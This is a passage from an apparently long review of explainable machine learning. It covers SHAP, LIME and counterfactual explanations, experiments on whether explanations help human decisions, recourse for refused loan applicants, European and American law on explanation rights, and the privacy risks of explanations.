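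SHAP got the directions right but the strengths wrong, in the terms of Ragodos and colleagues. The gap in average SHAP values between the worst machine and the recommended one was almost the same for implantation (15.8 units) and etching (15.1). In the experiment, changing only the implantation machine gained 12.4 units, while changing only the etching machine gained 47.5. Senoner and colleagues explain that process 25 ranked higher because the factory had used its bad machines more often. That explains the ranking but not the nearly equal gaps, because those are based on averages over the batches each machine handled. Some of the discrepancy may also be due to chance, since there was only one experimental batch.

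The headline result is that yield loss, the share of chips that fail, was 21.7% lower in the best group than the average of the historical batches. This comparison doesn't use the experiment's control group. It's weaker evidence than the table, because about half of the historical batches already had a yield above 85.5, so one more at 86.0 is unremarkable. The difference of 47.8 units within a single batch is much harder to dismiss, but it overstates the usual benefit because it compares the worst machines with the best.

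Hitachi ABB then applied the method to another chip, whose poor yield nobody had been able to explain. After engineers acted on two etching processes that the model had singled out, yield loss was 51.3% lower in July and August 2020 than it had been from February to June. There was no control group, so other changes at the plant could have contributed.

The older methods that were tried missed some or all of these faults. For the first chip, a lasso regression kept a single measurement, from process 25, and gave no weight to anything in process 166, where the experiment found the larger effect. For the second chip, the lasso kept nothing, even with terms for curves and interactions. The company's own tools, correlation analysis and expert knowledge, had also missed the two processes. These results strongly favour using a flexible model with SHAP, though a simpler search, such as comparing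 the average yield of the machines within each process, might have done as well.

Senoner and colleagues also ran a version of the Rashomon diagnostic. A random forest was about as accurate as the boosted trees, its ranking of the processes had a correlation of 0.93 with theirs, and it recommended the same two machines. Both models are collections of decision trees, so they may miss the same patterns, but this is a more thorough check than most studies include.

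### Proposing a hypothesis and confirming one

The factory study supports three different claims, and each rests on its own evidence:

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The model relies on measurements from processes 25 and 166 | SHAP values |
| Batches that pass through the recommended machines have higher yields | 240 batches kept out of the training |
| Switching to those machines raises the yield | The experiment |

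Many of the studies in Ragodos and colleagues' review have evidence for the first claim but present it as evidence for the second or third. Ragodos and colleagues conclude that researchers should use explanations mainly to propose hypotheses, then test these by other means. Senoner and colleagues had success with their method, but they too acknowledge that it works from correlations and can't guarantee causality, and that only an experiment can determine whether an action improves quality.

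Proposing hypotheses is valuable. The company had 200 processes that might have been at fault and was willing to test changes to two of them. SHAP identified two that mattered. If a suggestion had been wrong, the company would have lost part of a batch, whereas an economist who publishes a wrong suggestion as a result may never find out that it is wrong.

The second claim requires fresh data, because a search through thousands of features will find some that appear related to yield only by chance. If none of the 3,614 measurements were related to yield, testing each at the usual 5% level would still pick out about 180 of them. The researcher should therefore state the hypothesis, including its direction, before looking at the new data.

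To support the third claim, someone has to change the feature and see what happens, as the factory did. Senoner and colleagues suggest using their method to understand why customers leave, where confusing the claims could cost a firm money. A model might rely heavily on the number of calls to the complaints line, but making the line harder to reach would be unlikely to keep more customers. If an experiment is impossible, a researcher can look for an event that changed the feature for some people and not for others, for reasons unrelated to the outcome. Otherwise, she has to argue that the data include every common cause of the feature and the outcome, which SHAP can't show.

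A weight near zero needs the same caution. Senoner and colleagues give the example of an oven that always runs at the wrong temperature and spoils every product. Since the temperature never varies, no model trained on the factory's records can learn that it matters, and its SHAP value will be zero.

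## Do explanations help people decide better?

A loan officer or a page reviewer rarely wants an explanation for its own sake. She has a decision to make, and the explanation is supposed to help. Researchers have measured that help in several ways:

- Trust, usually by asking people how far they rely on the system or how sure they are of a decision.
- Agreement, the share of decisions that match the system's prediction.
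- Understanding, such as whether people can tell what the system would do in another case.
- Accuracy, the share of final decisions that are right.

An explanation can make people trust a classifier more and agree with it more often without making their decisions more accurate. For example, a reviewer might make the final decision on each of 100 web pages with the help of a filter that is right about 80 of them.

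| The reviewer sees | Correct predictions she accepts (of 80) | Wrong predictions she accepts (of 20) | Agreement | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 70 | 10 | 80% | 80 |
| Persuasive explanations | 78 | 18 | 96% | 80 |
| Explanations that expose errors | 78 | 4 | 82% | 94 |

Accepting a wrong prediction is over-reliance, and rejecting a correct one is under-reliance. The persuasive explanations eliminate the reviewer's under-reliance, but she accepts eight more wrong predictions as well as eight more correct ones, so her accuracy stays the same. A study that measured only agreement with the classifier would rank the persuasive explanations far above those that expose errors.

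The result also depends on the control group. Suppose people are right 60% of the time alone, 66% with a prediction and 64% with an explained prediction. A study that compares explained predictions with no help would report a gain of four points, even though adding the explanation lowered accuracy by two points. The fair control is therefore the same prediction without the explanation. Bansal and colleagues (2021) use a stricter standard in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, which is that a person and a system together should do better than either alone. The reviewer who sees only predictions does not meet this standard, because the filter alone would have got 80 pages right.

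### An investment game

Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz (2023), in *Expl(AI)ned*, used the fair control in an investment game. They recruited 607 people online to play investors, who each had 10 units and could either keep them or lend them to a borrower. An investor who lent the units ended up with 20 if the borrower repaid and none otherwise, so lending earned more on average than keeping them when the chance of repayment was above one half. The borrowers were real people who had already chosen whether to repay in an earlier study.

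Investors saw ten traits of each borrower, including patience, competitiveness, agreeableness and whether the borrower had older siblings. Bauer and colleagues deliberately picked traits that people would have no strong views about. The investors first made ten decisions alone, then 20 with a system's prediction of whether the borrower would repay. During those 20, one group also saw LIME's weights as coloured bars. Finally, all the investors decided alone again about the first ten borrowers, in a new order and without being told that these were repeats.

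| Accuracy | Alone, before | With the system | Alone, afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 60.3% | 63.1% | 62.7% |
| Prediction and LIME | 60.7% | 57.5% | 56.5% |

The two groups started level. The explanations cost people 5.6 percentage points while they could see them and 6.2 after they had gone.

Most of the damage came from decisions about the most competitive borrowers. LIME showed high competitiveness as strong evidence against repayment, but for some of these borrowers the system predicted repayment anyway. People with explanations overruled 46.5% of those predictions and were right 53.5% of the time. People without explanations overruled 21.2% and were right 78.9% of the time. In both groups the two figures add up to almost exactly 100%, so overruling the system was practically always a mistake for these borrowers. The explanations caused people to rely on the system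 too little, whereas the usual worry is that they will rely on it too much.

Double counting would explain this. Suppose the average chance of repayment is 50%, a borrower's other traits add 25 points, and his competitiveness subtracts 15. The system predicts 60%, which already accounts for his competitiveness. An investor who sees the long bar for competitiveness and subtracts the 15 points again gets 45% and decides not to lend.

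Bauer and colleagues also estimated how strongly each trait affected the decision to invest. The explanations raised the weight people gave to competitiveness by 240% and to patience by 95%, in the directions LIME had shown. They lowered the weight of agreeableness by 45%. People had relied on that trait most, but LIME showed it to be almost irrelevant. The weight of the prediction itself fell by 27%. Both groups expected the system to be right about 71% of the time, so people hadn't lost faith in it.

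Only some of these changes lasted. When people decided alone again, they kept much of the new weight they had given to competitiveness and patience, but went back to their old weight for agreeableness. They kept the lessons that agreed with their initial beliefs and dropped the one that contradicted them.

The framework of Kayande and colleagues fits this result uncomfortably well. On competitiveness, the explanations moved the investors' mental models towards the system's, but their decisions got worse. The investors got no feedback, unlike the users Kayande and colleagues studied. A loan officer eventually learns who repaid, so she might notice that she was turning away good borrowers.

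### Estate agents and the Green vote

Laypeople playing an abstract game may be easy to sway, so Bauer and colleagues ran a second experiment with 153 professionals from the German property industry. The participants estimated asking prices per square metre for real flats that differed in only three respects: the city (Frankfurt or Cologne), whether there was a balcony, and the Green party's share of the vote in the district. One group worked without help, one saw a system's predicted price, and one saw the prediction with SHAP values in euros. Before and after, everyone used sliders to show how much they thought each feature added to the price.

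Between the two rounds, beliefs changed by an average of €166 without help, €165 with predictions alone and €299 with explained predictions. The experts who saw predictions alone learned practically nothing about what drives prices, even after eight predictions each.

The experts also learned selectively. When a SHAP value had the opposite sign to an expert's initial belief, each additional €100 in the SHAP value was associated with an increase of about €30 in her final belief. When the signs agreed, the increase was about €47. For beliefs that the experts had held confidently, it was about €15 when the signs differed and €45 when they agreed.

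Bauer and colleagues call this confirmation bias, because a rational learner would not give an explanation more weight just for agreeing with her. That is true if she knows how reliable the explanations are. If she doesn't, an explanation that contradicts something she has good reason to believe is also evidence against the system, and she may be right to discount it. The experiment doesn't show whether participants were being stubborn or using sound judgement, and either could explain why the difference was largest for confident beliefs.

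In the last task, each expert priced one flat in Chemnitz, a mid-sized city in eastern Germany with a very different housing market. None of them had any help.

| Green vote in the district | Had no help earlier | Had seen predictions | Had seen predictions and SHAP values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | €4,752 | €5,141 | €3,140 |
| High | €5,231 | €4,600 | €6,092 |

In Frankfurt and Cologne, the SHAP values had shown a difference of about €1,265 between a strongly and a weakly Green district. In Chemnitz, where flats are much cheaper, the experts who had seen these values estimated the difference at €2,952, compared with €479 among those who had worked without help. The experts who had seen the values treated an explanation of a model as a fact about the world, a mistake Ragodos and colleagues also found in many business studies.

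We can have little confidence in the exact amounts. If the experts were spread evenly over the conditions, each average is based on fewer than 20 people, and the differences for strongly Green districts are significant only at the 10% level. Although the explanations changed the estimates a great deal, Bauer and colleagues found no significant difference in how close the groups came to the actual prices.

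### Knowing when to hand the task over

A person can also let a system decide some cases on its own. This helps if she knows which cases she is bad at. Suppose an agent is right about 90% of ordinary flats and 60% of unusual ones, half of her flats are unusual, and the system is right 80% of the time on both kinds. Alone, she is right 75% of the time. If she hands over the unusual flats, the two together are right 85% of the time, which is better than either alone. If she hands over half her flats at random, they are right only 77.5% of the time.

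von Zahn, Liebich and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing (Not) to Know*, tested whether explanations help people to judge their own ability. They had 149 German estate agents predict flat prices and 200 finance and insurance professionals predict whether borrowers would repay loans. For each case, the participants said how confident they were and chose between making the prediction themselves and delegating it to the system, whose answer they saw only at the end. Before they started, a randomly chosen group studied charts of SHAP values that showed how each feature affected the system's predictions in general, along with three examples. The others got no explanation.

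Those who had seen the charts judged their own ability more accurately. They delegated more often and to better effect. The benefit appeared mainly when the charts showed that the system's logic differed from their own, which made them less confident. They had been overconfident, so this brought their confidence closer to the truth. von Zahn and colleagues give the example of a loan officer who sees that the system pays close attention to whether an applicant is a new client, which she had thought unimportant. She begins to doubt her judgement of new clients and passes them on. (If her judgement of new clients is in fact good, the same doubt makes her rely on the system too much.)

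Two studies with three authors in common thus found that explanations did harm in one case and helped in the other. Two differences in design may explain this. The agents saw global explanations before the task, so no single bar could distract them from a prediction. They also could not overrule the system once they had delegated a case, so they could not count the same evidence twice. Von Zahn and colleagues found no change in how people solved the tasks or in how well they understood the system. The explanation helped because people learned something about themselves from it, which designers of explanations seldom aim for.

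### Eight versions of SHAP in front of reviewers

The dispute over what should replace an unknown feature has produced many versions of SHAP. Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, tested whether the choice of version matters to the people who read the results. They trained neural networks to compute each of eight versions, so that speed and sampling noise would not differ between them. They had 37 people review cases from five data sets, including card payments from a real fraud-detection system.

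The screen resembled the tools fraud analysts use. It showed the model's score, the case's data, a bar chart of the four features with the largest weights, and short sentences generated from those weights, such as "Age value of 70 is high". Control reviews included the score but no explanation. Reviewers decided whether the case was a risk, rated their confidence as weak, moderate or strong, and marked the explanation as clear or confusing. The study collected 3,735 reviews.

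The results in the table are odds ratios. The odds of a right decision are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, and a ratio of 1 means no difference. Accuracy and confidence are compared with reviews without an explanation, and clarity is compared with the average explanation.

| What replaces an unknown feature | Accuracy | Confidence | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1.04 | 1.20 | 0.57 |
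| The feature's average | 1.05 | 1.49 | 1.17 |
| Any value in its range, all equally likely | 0.84 | 1.02 | 0.79 |
| Values taken together from background cases | 0.76 | 1.11 | 1.18 |
| Values drawn separately for each feature | 1.19 | 1.20 | 1.52 |
| Values from cases that match the known features | 0.99 | 1.58 | 1.23 |
| Values from a counterfactual case | 1.02 | 1.55 | 1.25 |
| Values from cases with scores in a chosen range | 0.79 | 1.30 | 0.68 |

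No version had a reliable effect on accuracy. Three versions clearly raised confidence, and the largest increase came from conditioning on the known features, the approach that Aas and colleagues defended as more correct. The typical review took 16% longer with explanations that used zero as the replacement than with no explanation.

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues conclude that explanations carry a serious risk of automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's output without checking it. Their figures support only a weaker conclusion, that reviewers were more confident with explanations but not right more often. That is a problem if a firm uses reviewers' confidence to decide which cases need a second look. But showing that reviewers relied too much on the model would require comparing how often they accepted wrong predictions with and without explanations. The researchers also write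 in their summary that explanations consistently raised confidence, although for about half of the versions the increase could be due to chance.

The null result for accuracy is also uncertain. For the clearest version, the estimate is 1.19, with a margin of error from about 0.8 to 1.7. If reviewers are right 80% of the time without an explanation, their accuracy with this version could be anywhere from 77% to 87%, a difference that would matter to a bank.

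Only five of the 37 participants were professional fraud analysts. Most of the rest knew machine learning well, and 25 were already familiar with Shapley values, so ignorance of the method can't explain why they gained so little. But on four of the five data sets, fewer than one participant in seven claimed any knowledge of the subject.

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues then checked whether common technical measures predict how clear people find an explanation and how confident they feel. They measured how concentrated each explanation's weights were and, as a common test of faithfulness, how the model's output changed when the explanation's top features were removed. None of the measures was associated with greater clarity or confidence. People were less confident with more concentrated explanations, although researchers often assume that short explanations are easier to use. These results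 are a good reason not to advertise a faithful method as clear, but they are not a reason to stop measuring faithfulness. It would be more useful to test whether faithful explanations lead to better decisions, but this comparison covered only clarity and confidence.

### Counterfactuals and written narratives

All these experiments used feature weights. Even the audit's counterfactual version is a bar chart of weights, measured from a counterfactual case instead of an average one. Its failure to improve accuracy is therefore weak evidence about the short lists of words that Martens and Provost proposed. A reader can judge whether the words in such a list are a good reason for the classification.

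There is reason to expect LIME and counterfactual explanations to lead people into different mistakes. The investors went wrong because LIME gave them a long bar for evidence that the system had already outweighed. A counterfactual explanation of a prediction of repayment would have listed only traits that supported the prediction, such as the borrower's patience, and left out his competitiveness, so the investors would not have been tempted to count it twice. But people may accept wrong decisions more readily when they see only the evidence for them. Counterfactual explanations might therefore reduce under-reliance while increasing over-reliance, and a trial would have to measure both.

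In *Tell me a story!*, Martens, Hinns and colleagues (2025) propose using a language model to turn the output of SHAP or a counterfactual search into prose. Martens and colleagues say elsewhere that simplified narratives may be enough for some of the people affected by a system to accept its actions. Prose is easier to read than a table of weights. It can also explain why the evidence supports the conclusion, which Gregor and Benbasat found a mere trace does not do.

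But that reason comes from the language model. Given high weights for "casino" and "bonus", it might write that gambling sites attract customers with bonuses, which is true but isn't something the filter has represented. If the filter had instead given a high weight to "welcome" because of an accident in its training data, the language model could write a plausible reason for that too, and a reviewer who should have been suspicious would be reassured. Asking people whether they find a narrative convincing can't detect this problem, since they would find the most misleading narratives convincing. Researchers would have to plant such accidents in a model and count how many of them readers catch.

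The audit used a simple version of the same idea, adding sentences built from fixed templates to every explanation. Accuracy did not improve, but because nobody saw the chart without them, the audit can't show whether the sentences helped or hindered.

### Are the tasks artificial, or the explanations bad?

Studies disagree about whether explanations improve performance. Von Zahn and colleagues cite Senoner and colleagues (2024) for gains, Cecil and colleagues (2024) for negligible effects, and Bauer and colleagues for losses. Relying on other people's summaries to count studies on each side is risky. For example, in a passage about the negative effects of explanations, Ragodos and colleagues mention work by Hassan and colleagues (2025) on health care and by Lee and Ram (2024) on false information alongside *Knowing (Not) to Know*, whose main result is a gain.

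Defenders of explanations can argue that the results were disappointing because the experiments used an abstract game or whichever explanation the software happened to produce. Martens, Bauer and colleagues give two invented examples of what a badly chosen explanation can do. In the first, a system predicts that a defendant is unlikely to reoffend, and its explanation lists his unstable job, weak ties to the community and criminal record as the most important features. The judge reads the list as evidence against him and rejects a plea agreement. In the second, a credit officer gets SHAP values for 20 features, can't make sense of them, and ignores a system that would have improved her lending.

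The judge makes the same mistake as the investors who overruled predictions about competitive borrowers. This supports the complaint about bad explanations, because a designer who had thought about the investors' task would not have shown them the strongest evidence against a prediction without making clear that the prediction already took it into account.

The objection that the tasks were artificial is weaker. It applies to the investment game, which Bauer and colleagues made abstract on purpose. But their estate agents priced real flats, and the reviewers in the audit worked on a realistic screen, partly with real payments. Neither study found a gain in accuracy.

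The best field evidence that explanations help comes from the semiconductor factory in Switzerland, where engineers used SHAP to find two faulty processes and an experiment confirmed the improvement. The engineers wanted to know what was lowering the yield. Even an accurate prediction of the yield could not have shown that, so all the useful information came from the explanation. The people who used LIME to tell a good classifier from a bad one were in a similar position, because their question was about the classifier. A fraud reviewer, by contrast, wants to know whether a payment is fraudulent. The prediction already answers that question, so an explanation can improve on it only by showing her when not to believe the prediction.

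An explanation can help a person decide better only if she knows something the model doesn't. The investors saw the same ten traits as the system but knew less about what the traits meant, so most of them would have done best to follow the prediction. No form of explanation could have changed this. A manager looking at the page that Martens and Provost's classifier blocked for the words "searches" and "airline" is much better placed to judge the decision, because she can read the page, she knows what airlines are, and the explanation shows her where to look. Experiments so far have mostly studied people in the investors' position, although explanations are most promising for people in the manager's.

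### A trial that would decide

A fair trial would therefore use a task in which people can check the system's reasons against something they know, such as blocked web pages. It would assign reviewers at random to one of six conditions:

1. No system.
2. The prediction alone.
3. The prediction with SHAP or LIME weights.
4. The prediction with a counterfactual explanation.
5. The prediction with a narrative that a language model has written from one of these.
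6. The prediction with a sham explanation, made up of words picked at random from the page.

The sham explanation, which consists of random words, tests for persuasion. If it increases agreement as much as the real explanation does, people are responding to being given a reason, whatever its content.

The researchers should count accepted errors and rejected correct predictions separately, because the two can cancel out, as they did for the imaginary reviewer at the start. They should include enough pages that the system gets wrong, or the count of accepted errors will be too small to be informative. Half of the reviewers should be told their results after each batch. If this feedback removes the harm that Bauer and colleagues found, their result matters most for decisions whose outcome stays unknown, such as refused loans. A last round without the system would show what the reviewers had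 learned and whether it was correct.

Such a trial would have to be large. Detecting a rise in accuracy from 80% to 83%, with the usual safeguards against chance, takes about 2,600 independent reviews per condition. The audit had about 415 for each of its nine conditions, if the reviews were evenly divided, and could have reliably detected only a rise of about seven points or more. A three-point improvement could easily be worthwhile for a firm handling millions of payments, but the experiments so far would probably have missed it.

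## What explanation a person affected by a decision needs

A fraud reviewer uses an explanation to make a better decision, but an applicant whom a bank has refused may want to understand the refusal, contest it, or get a different answer next time. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) propose these three aims and argue that none requires explaining a model's internal logic.

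Suppose a bank lends to anyone with at least 60 points, where

points = 2 × income in thousands of dollars + 4 × years in present job − 20 if there is a bankruptcy on record

The applicant earns $32,000, has been in her job for two years and has a bankruptcy on record, so she gets 64 + 8 − 20 = 52 points. The average applicant earns $35,000 and has been in the same job for five years, and one applicant in twenty has a bankruptcy. The bank could explain the refusal in any of these ways:

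| Explanation | What she reads |
|---|---|
| SHAP weights, compared with the average applicant | Bankruptcy −19, years in job −12, income −6 |
| Counterfactual | "With an income of $36,000 you would have got the loan" |
| Readable rule | The formula and the threshold |

The weights help her understand the refusal, because they show that the bankruptcy counted most against her. They don't show that another $4,000 of income would have been enough. The counterfactual does, but it may leave her thinking that the bank refused her over her income, which counted least against her.

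A counterfactual about income may not help a person who wants to contest a decision. If her record includes a bankruptcy that belongs to someone else with the same name, she would discover the error from the weights or the formula, but not from a counterfactual that mentions only income. Wachter and colleagues count checking for such errors among the main uses of counterfactuals and recommend giving people several different ones, but this helps only if one of them mentions the wrong entry.

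The formula serves all three aims only because it is short and the bank is willing to publish it. Without the formula, the applicant needs both a list of the factors that counted against her and examples of changes that would have reversed the decision.

### The nearest case that gets the loan

Wachter and colleagues look for the changed case x′ that is closest to the real case x and gets the wanted score y′:

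argmin over x′, max over λ, of [ λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′) ]

The first term penalises a changed case whose score f(x′) misses the target, and the second penalises distance from the real case. The program finds the best x′ for one value of λ, then raises λ and repeats until the score is close enough to the target. Different random starting points can produce different solutions, which can serve as a varied set of explanations.

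The distance adds up the changes in all the features, each divided by how much that feature typically varies:

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

MAD is the median absolute deviation, the middle value of people's distances from the median. If it is $8,000 for income and two years for time in the job, raising the applicant's income by $4,000 costs 0.5, while two more years in the job cost 1. The search therefore chooses income. Adding up absolute changes favours changing few features, whereas squared changes would spread the adjustment over both. (Bankruptcy needs special treatment. Most people have none, so its MAD is zero and the formula would divide by zero.)

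Wachter and colleagues showed how the choice of distance affects the answers, using a neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade average, entrance exam score and race. They asked what would have to change for a student to get an average prediction. With plain squared distance, the answers included changing one student's earlier grade average from 2.7 to 8.4 and another's from 3.7 to −1.6. With the MAD distance, the earlier grades stayed as they were. In the five examples they print, the answers for the three white students changed only the exam score, but those for both black students also changed their race to white.

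If a counterfactual explanation changes a person's race, that is evidence that the model treated her differently because of her race. Wachter and colleagues warn that a counterfactual that doesn't change race is not evidence that the model ignored it, because a smaller change to other features may also have been enough to alter the decision.

They describe Martens and Provost's method as the closest to their own in machine learning, but object that it only removes words and doesn't extend easily to continuous values such as income. Fernández-Loría and colleagues later extended it by replacing features with values fixed in advance, such as averages. For this applicant, the extended method gives different reasons. An average income would bring her to only 58 points, so income alone is not an explanation. Five years in the job would bring her to 64 points and a clean record to 72, so either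 is an explanation by itself. Replacing features with typical values shows which of her unusual features led to the decision, while the nearest case shows how small a change would have reversed it.

### When the advice doesn't work

Recourse is a change that a person could make to obtain a different decision. The most similar case that would receive a different decision may not offer recourse, since it may require the person to be younger or of another race. Even a change the person can make may not alter the decision, because the formula used to find that case holds every other feature constant, and in practice other features may change too.

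Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, illustrate this with income and length of employment. If the refused applicant takes a new job that pays $36,000, her years in the job drop to zero and she gets 52 points again. If she stays another year and gets a $2,000 raise, half the increase specified in the explanation, she reaches 60 points and gets the loan.

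Wachter and colleagues deliberately left out a causal model because such models are hard to build and to explain to laypeople, and because finding errors in the data doesn't require one. These reasons justify the omission well when the applicant wants to contest the decision, but poorly when she follows the explanation as advice.

A borrower can also lower her predicted risk without becoming any more likely to repay. In the earlier example, heavy debt causes default, but the bank's model uses only the number of credit cards. If a borrower with heavy debt cancels her cards, her predicted risk falls from 50% to 10%, while her real risk stays at 50%. Barocas and colleagues regard such gaming as another mismatch between a feature and the action behind it, and conclude that only a model built on real causes could rule it out.

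They identify three further assumptions behind explanations that highlight a few features:

- **The training data show which changes are comparable.** A second lender with the same formula might have data in which the MAD for years in the job is five. Two more years would then cost 0.4, less than the 0.5 for income, so this lender would tell the same applicant to stay in her job. Neither figure reflects what the change would cost her in money, time or effort.
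- **The features matter only to this decision.** Someone who needs a new job for its health insurance won't keep the old one to please a lender. She may also harm her chances by changing a feature that the explanation didn't mention.
- **The model is stable, steady in direction and limited to yes or no.** Lenders retrain their models. A model may favour people with two to four years in a job over those with five or more, so someone who overshoots the target may be refused again. And a change that secures a loan at a high interest rate may be no guide to getting a low one.

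Some of these problems have partial remedies. A developer can constrain a model so that every increase in income raises an applicant's score, and a bank can state the interest rate and list the features that must not get worse. According to Barocas and colleagues, Wachter and colleagues want counterfactuals to be legally binding, so that an applicant who makes the change gets the loan even if the model has changed since. This would protect the applicant, but the bank would have to lend to people who had only gamed the model, or whose prospects had worsened in a recession. Putting an expiry date on the counterfactual would limit the bank's risk.

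The burden of making a change is harder to account for, because it differs from person to person. To give good advice, the bank would need to know about the applicant's health, family and plans, and collecting that information intrudes on the independence that the explanation should support. If the bank instead asks her to choose among many options, it reveals more of its model. Barocas and colleagues propose that lenders disclose how they generate explanations, and that lawmakers consider requiring lenders to act in the applicant's interest, as a lawyer must for a client. Such a duty would limit a lender's freedom to choose whichever explanation suits it.

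### What European law requires

The Court of Justice of the European Union held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, contains a binding right to an explanation. Wachter and colleagues had written in 2017 that it did not. In that case, a mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract for €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy. When she asked why, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain data about her equal weight, and sent her a score that indicated very good credit.

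The judgment concerns fully automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects. The person affected can demand a concise, intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied", and must be able to understand which of her data the system used. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard. The Court added that the national court could find it sufficient to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

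That last point favours counterfactuals, but a single counterfactual can leave out data the bank used. "With an income of $36,000 you would have got the loan" doesn't tell the applicant that the bank used her bankruptcy. A bare table of SHAP values may show which data mattered, but a layperson would struggle to understand it. A safer answer would list the data the bank used and give several counterfactuals in plain words. Because of the words "actually applied", anyone who relies on an imitation of the model, such as LIME's, should also check it against the model itself.

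Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's law on AI systems, adds a right for people harmed by a decision that rests on a high-risk system, such as one for credit scoring, even if an employee makes the final choice. They can ask the firm for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it. SHAP weights, put into words, might supply the main elements, while a single counterfactual could leave one out. Neither would show the applicant whether the loan officer followed or overruled the score.

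It is unclear when a bank must comply with Article 86. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus. According to The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the amendment postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III to 2 December 2027 for systems that assess creditworthiness. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so unless another clause moves it, it has applied since 2 August 2026. But the rules that define a high-risk system are in Section 1, so a bank could argue that it has no such system until December 2027.

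The Legal 500 reports that the Act will cover a high-risk system in use before the new date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Lenders retrain their models routinely, so many cases could depend on whether retraining alone counts as a significant design change.

### What American law requires

American lenders have long had to give reasons for refusing credit. Barocas and colleagues describe the rules as of 2019, and regulators may have revised the details since. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, require lenders to send a refused applicant the specific principal reasons, in practice no more than four. The Fair Credit Reporting Act requires a similar list of key factors. Regulation B's sample reasons include "length of employment" and "bankruptcy". A lender doesn't have to say whether a value was too high or too low, or by how much.

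The official interpretation of Regulation B suggests two ways to find the reasons. A lender can compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average among people who only just passed, or with the average among all applicants. By the second comparison, the refused applicant is 19 points below average for bankruptcy, 12 for years in the job and 6 for income. These are exactly her SHAP weights, because the formula only adds up points.

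A SHAP list can therefore fit these rules well, once the lender puts the largest negative weights into words. When a model's features interact, it is less clear how many points an applicant gets for any one factor, and different versions of SHAP may rank different reasons highest.

A counterfactual is riskier as the only explanation. Under Regulation B, "no factor that was a principal reason for adverse action may be excluded", and the sentence about income leaves out the bankruptcy. Barocas and colleagues add that counterfactuals highlight what is easiest to change, so they might hide a decision based mainly on race. This objection is serious because the statute behind these notices prohibits discrimination. A lender could still add a counterfactual to the list of reasons. Congress wanted the notices to educate consumers, and "$4,000 more would have been enough" teaches an applicant more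 than "income insufficient".

### Hiding Likes from an advertiser

Sometimes a person wants to change what a model infers about her without changing anything about herself. A loan applicant who did this would be gaming the model, but the wish is reasonable when an advertiser is guessing someone's religion or sexual orientation. In *Enhancing Transparency and Control when Drawing Data-Driven Inferences about Individuals*, Chen, Fraiberger and colleagues (2016) used Martens and Provost's counterfactual explanations to find which Facebook Likes a user would have to hide to prevent such an inference. They call hiding these Likes "cloaking".

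Chen and colleagues used data from 164,883 Americans who had agreed to share their profiles and survey answers. They trained models to predict 23 characteristics and assumed that, for each characteristic, an advertiser targets the 10% of users with the highest scores. They then removed each targeted user's Likes in order of their effect on the score until the user fell out of the target group.

| Characteristic | Likes to hide, all targeted users | If the inference is true | If it is false | All targeted users, naive Bayes model |
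|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 23 | 7.5 | 9.9 | 5.6 | 50.6 |
| Gay | 5.7 | 10.9 | 3.2 | 17.8 |
| Muslim | 11.7 | 27.8 | 2.9 | 31.1 |
| Female | 10.0 | 10.0 | 5.5 | 320.7 |

Users had hundreds of Likes on average, so they usually needed to hide only 2–4% of them. False inferences were easier to prevent than true ones for 20 of the 23 characteristics, presumably because they rest on a few accidental Likes. True inferences have support throughout a person's behaviour, which is unfortunate for users who most want to keep a characteristic private.

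The last column shows how easily a firm could frustrate users who try to hide their Likes. Naive Bayes treats Likes as independent evidence, so it counts related Likes several times over, and users have to hide many more of them. Chen and colleagues found that it predicted only slightly less well than the other models, so an advertiser could use it to make hiding much harder without removing any of the users' controls.

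These figures come from calculations on stored data, which assume that the firm ignores the hidden Likes and doesn't retrain its model. They don't measure whether people would use the option. A later paper, *The Impact of Cloaking Digital Footprints on User Privacy and Personalization* (2023), describes the strategy as effective at the time of cloaking, but that description doesn't cover what happens as users later Like new pages.

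### What an explanation gives away

The method that protects one person's privacy can reveal private details about someone else. Some counterfactual methods, such as NICE, copy values from a real case. If the bank tells the applicant that she would have got the loan at age 41, with a certain income and postcode, it may be describing an actual borrower. Someone who recognises that borrower could learn a private detail from the rest of the explanation. Martens and colleagues call this an explanation linkage attack. They also cite research on attacks that use explanations to find out whether a particular person was in the training data. A person's presence in the data is sensitive if the data come from a clinic, for example.

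Explanations can expose the bank's rules too. If the applicant learns that either $4,000 more income or two more years in her job would have been enough, she can work out that the bank treats a year in a job like $2,000 of income. If she also knows that the model simply adds up points for income, years in the job and bankruptcy, she can work out the exact test for every applicant with a bankruptcy. Reconstructing a more complex model takes more explanations, but Martens and colleagues warn that it is also possible.

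The risk of revealing an explanation depends on what people can do with it. If the bank checks payslips, a loan applicant who learns that income counts still has to earn more, whereas a fraudster who learns that round amounts look suspicious can easily avoid them. The case for secrecy is therefore much weaker for loans than for fraud detection. A bank can also reduce the risk to borrowers' privacy by using invented values in the explanation instead of copying a real case, as long as it checks that the explanation still holds.

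The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected a general exemption for trade secrets. A firm that claims one must show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the applicant may see. This also lets someone independent check the explanation. The Austrian case shows why that is useful, since the score Dun & Bradstreet sent the woman contradicted the assessment that had led to her being refused the contract.

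### What applicants do with an explanation

Courts still have to decide whether one counterfactual can ever be enough under the GDPR, and what the "main elements" of a decision are under the AI Act. Better evidence about applicants would help the courts. Wachter and colleagues computed their explanations without giving them to anyone, and Barocas and colleagues support their objections with arguments rather than measurements. They call for research that follows people over time to see which steps led to a better decision.

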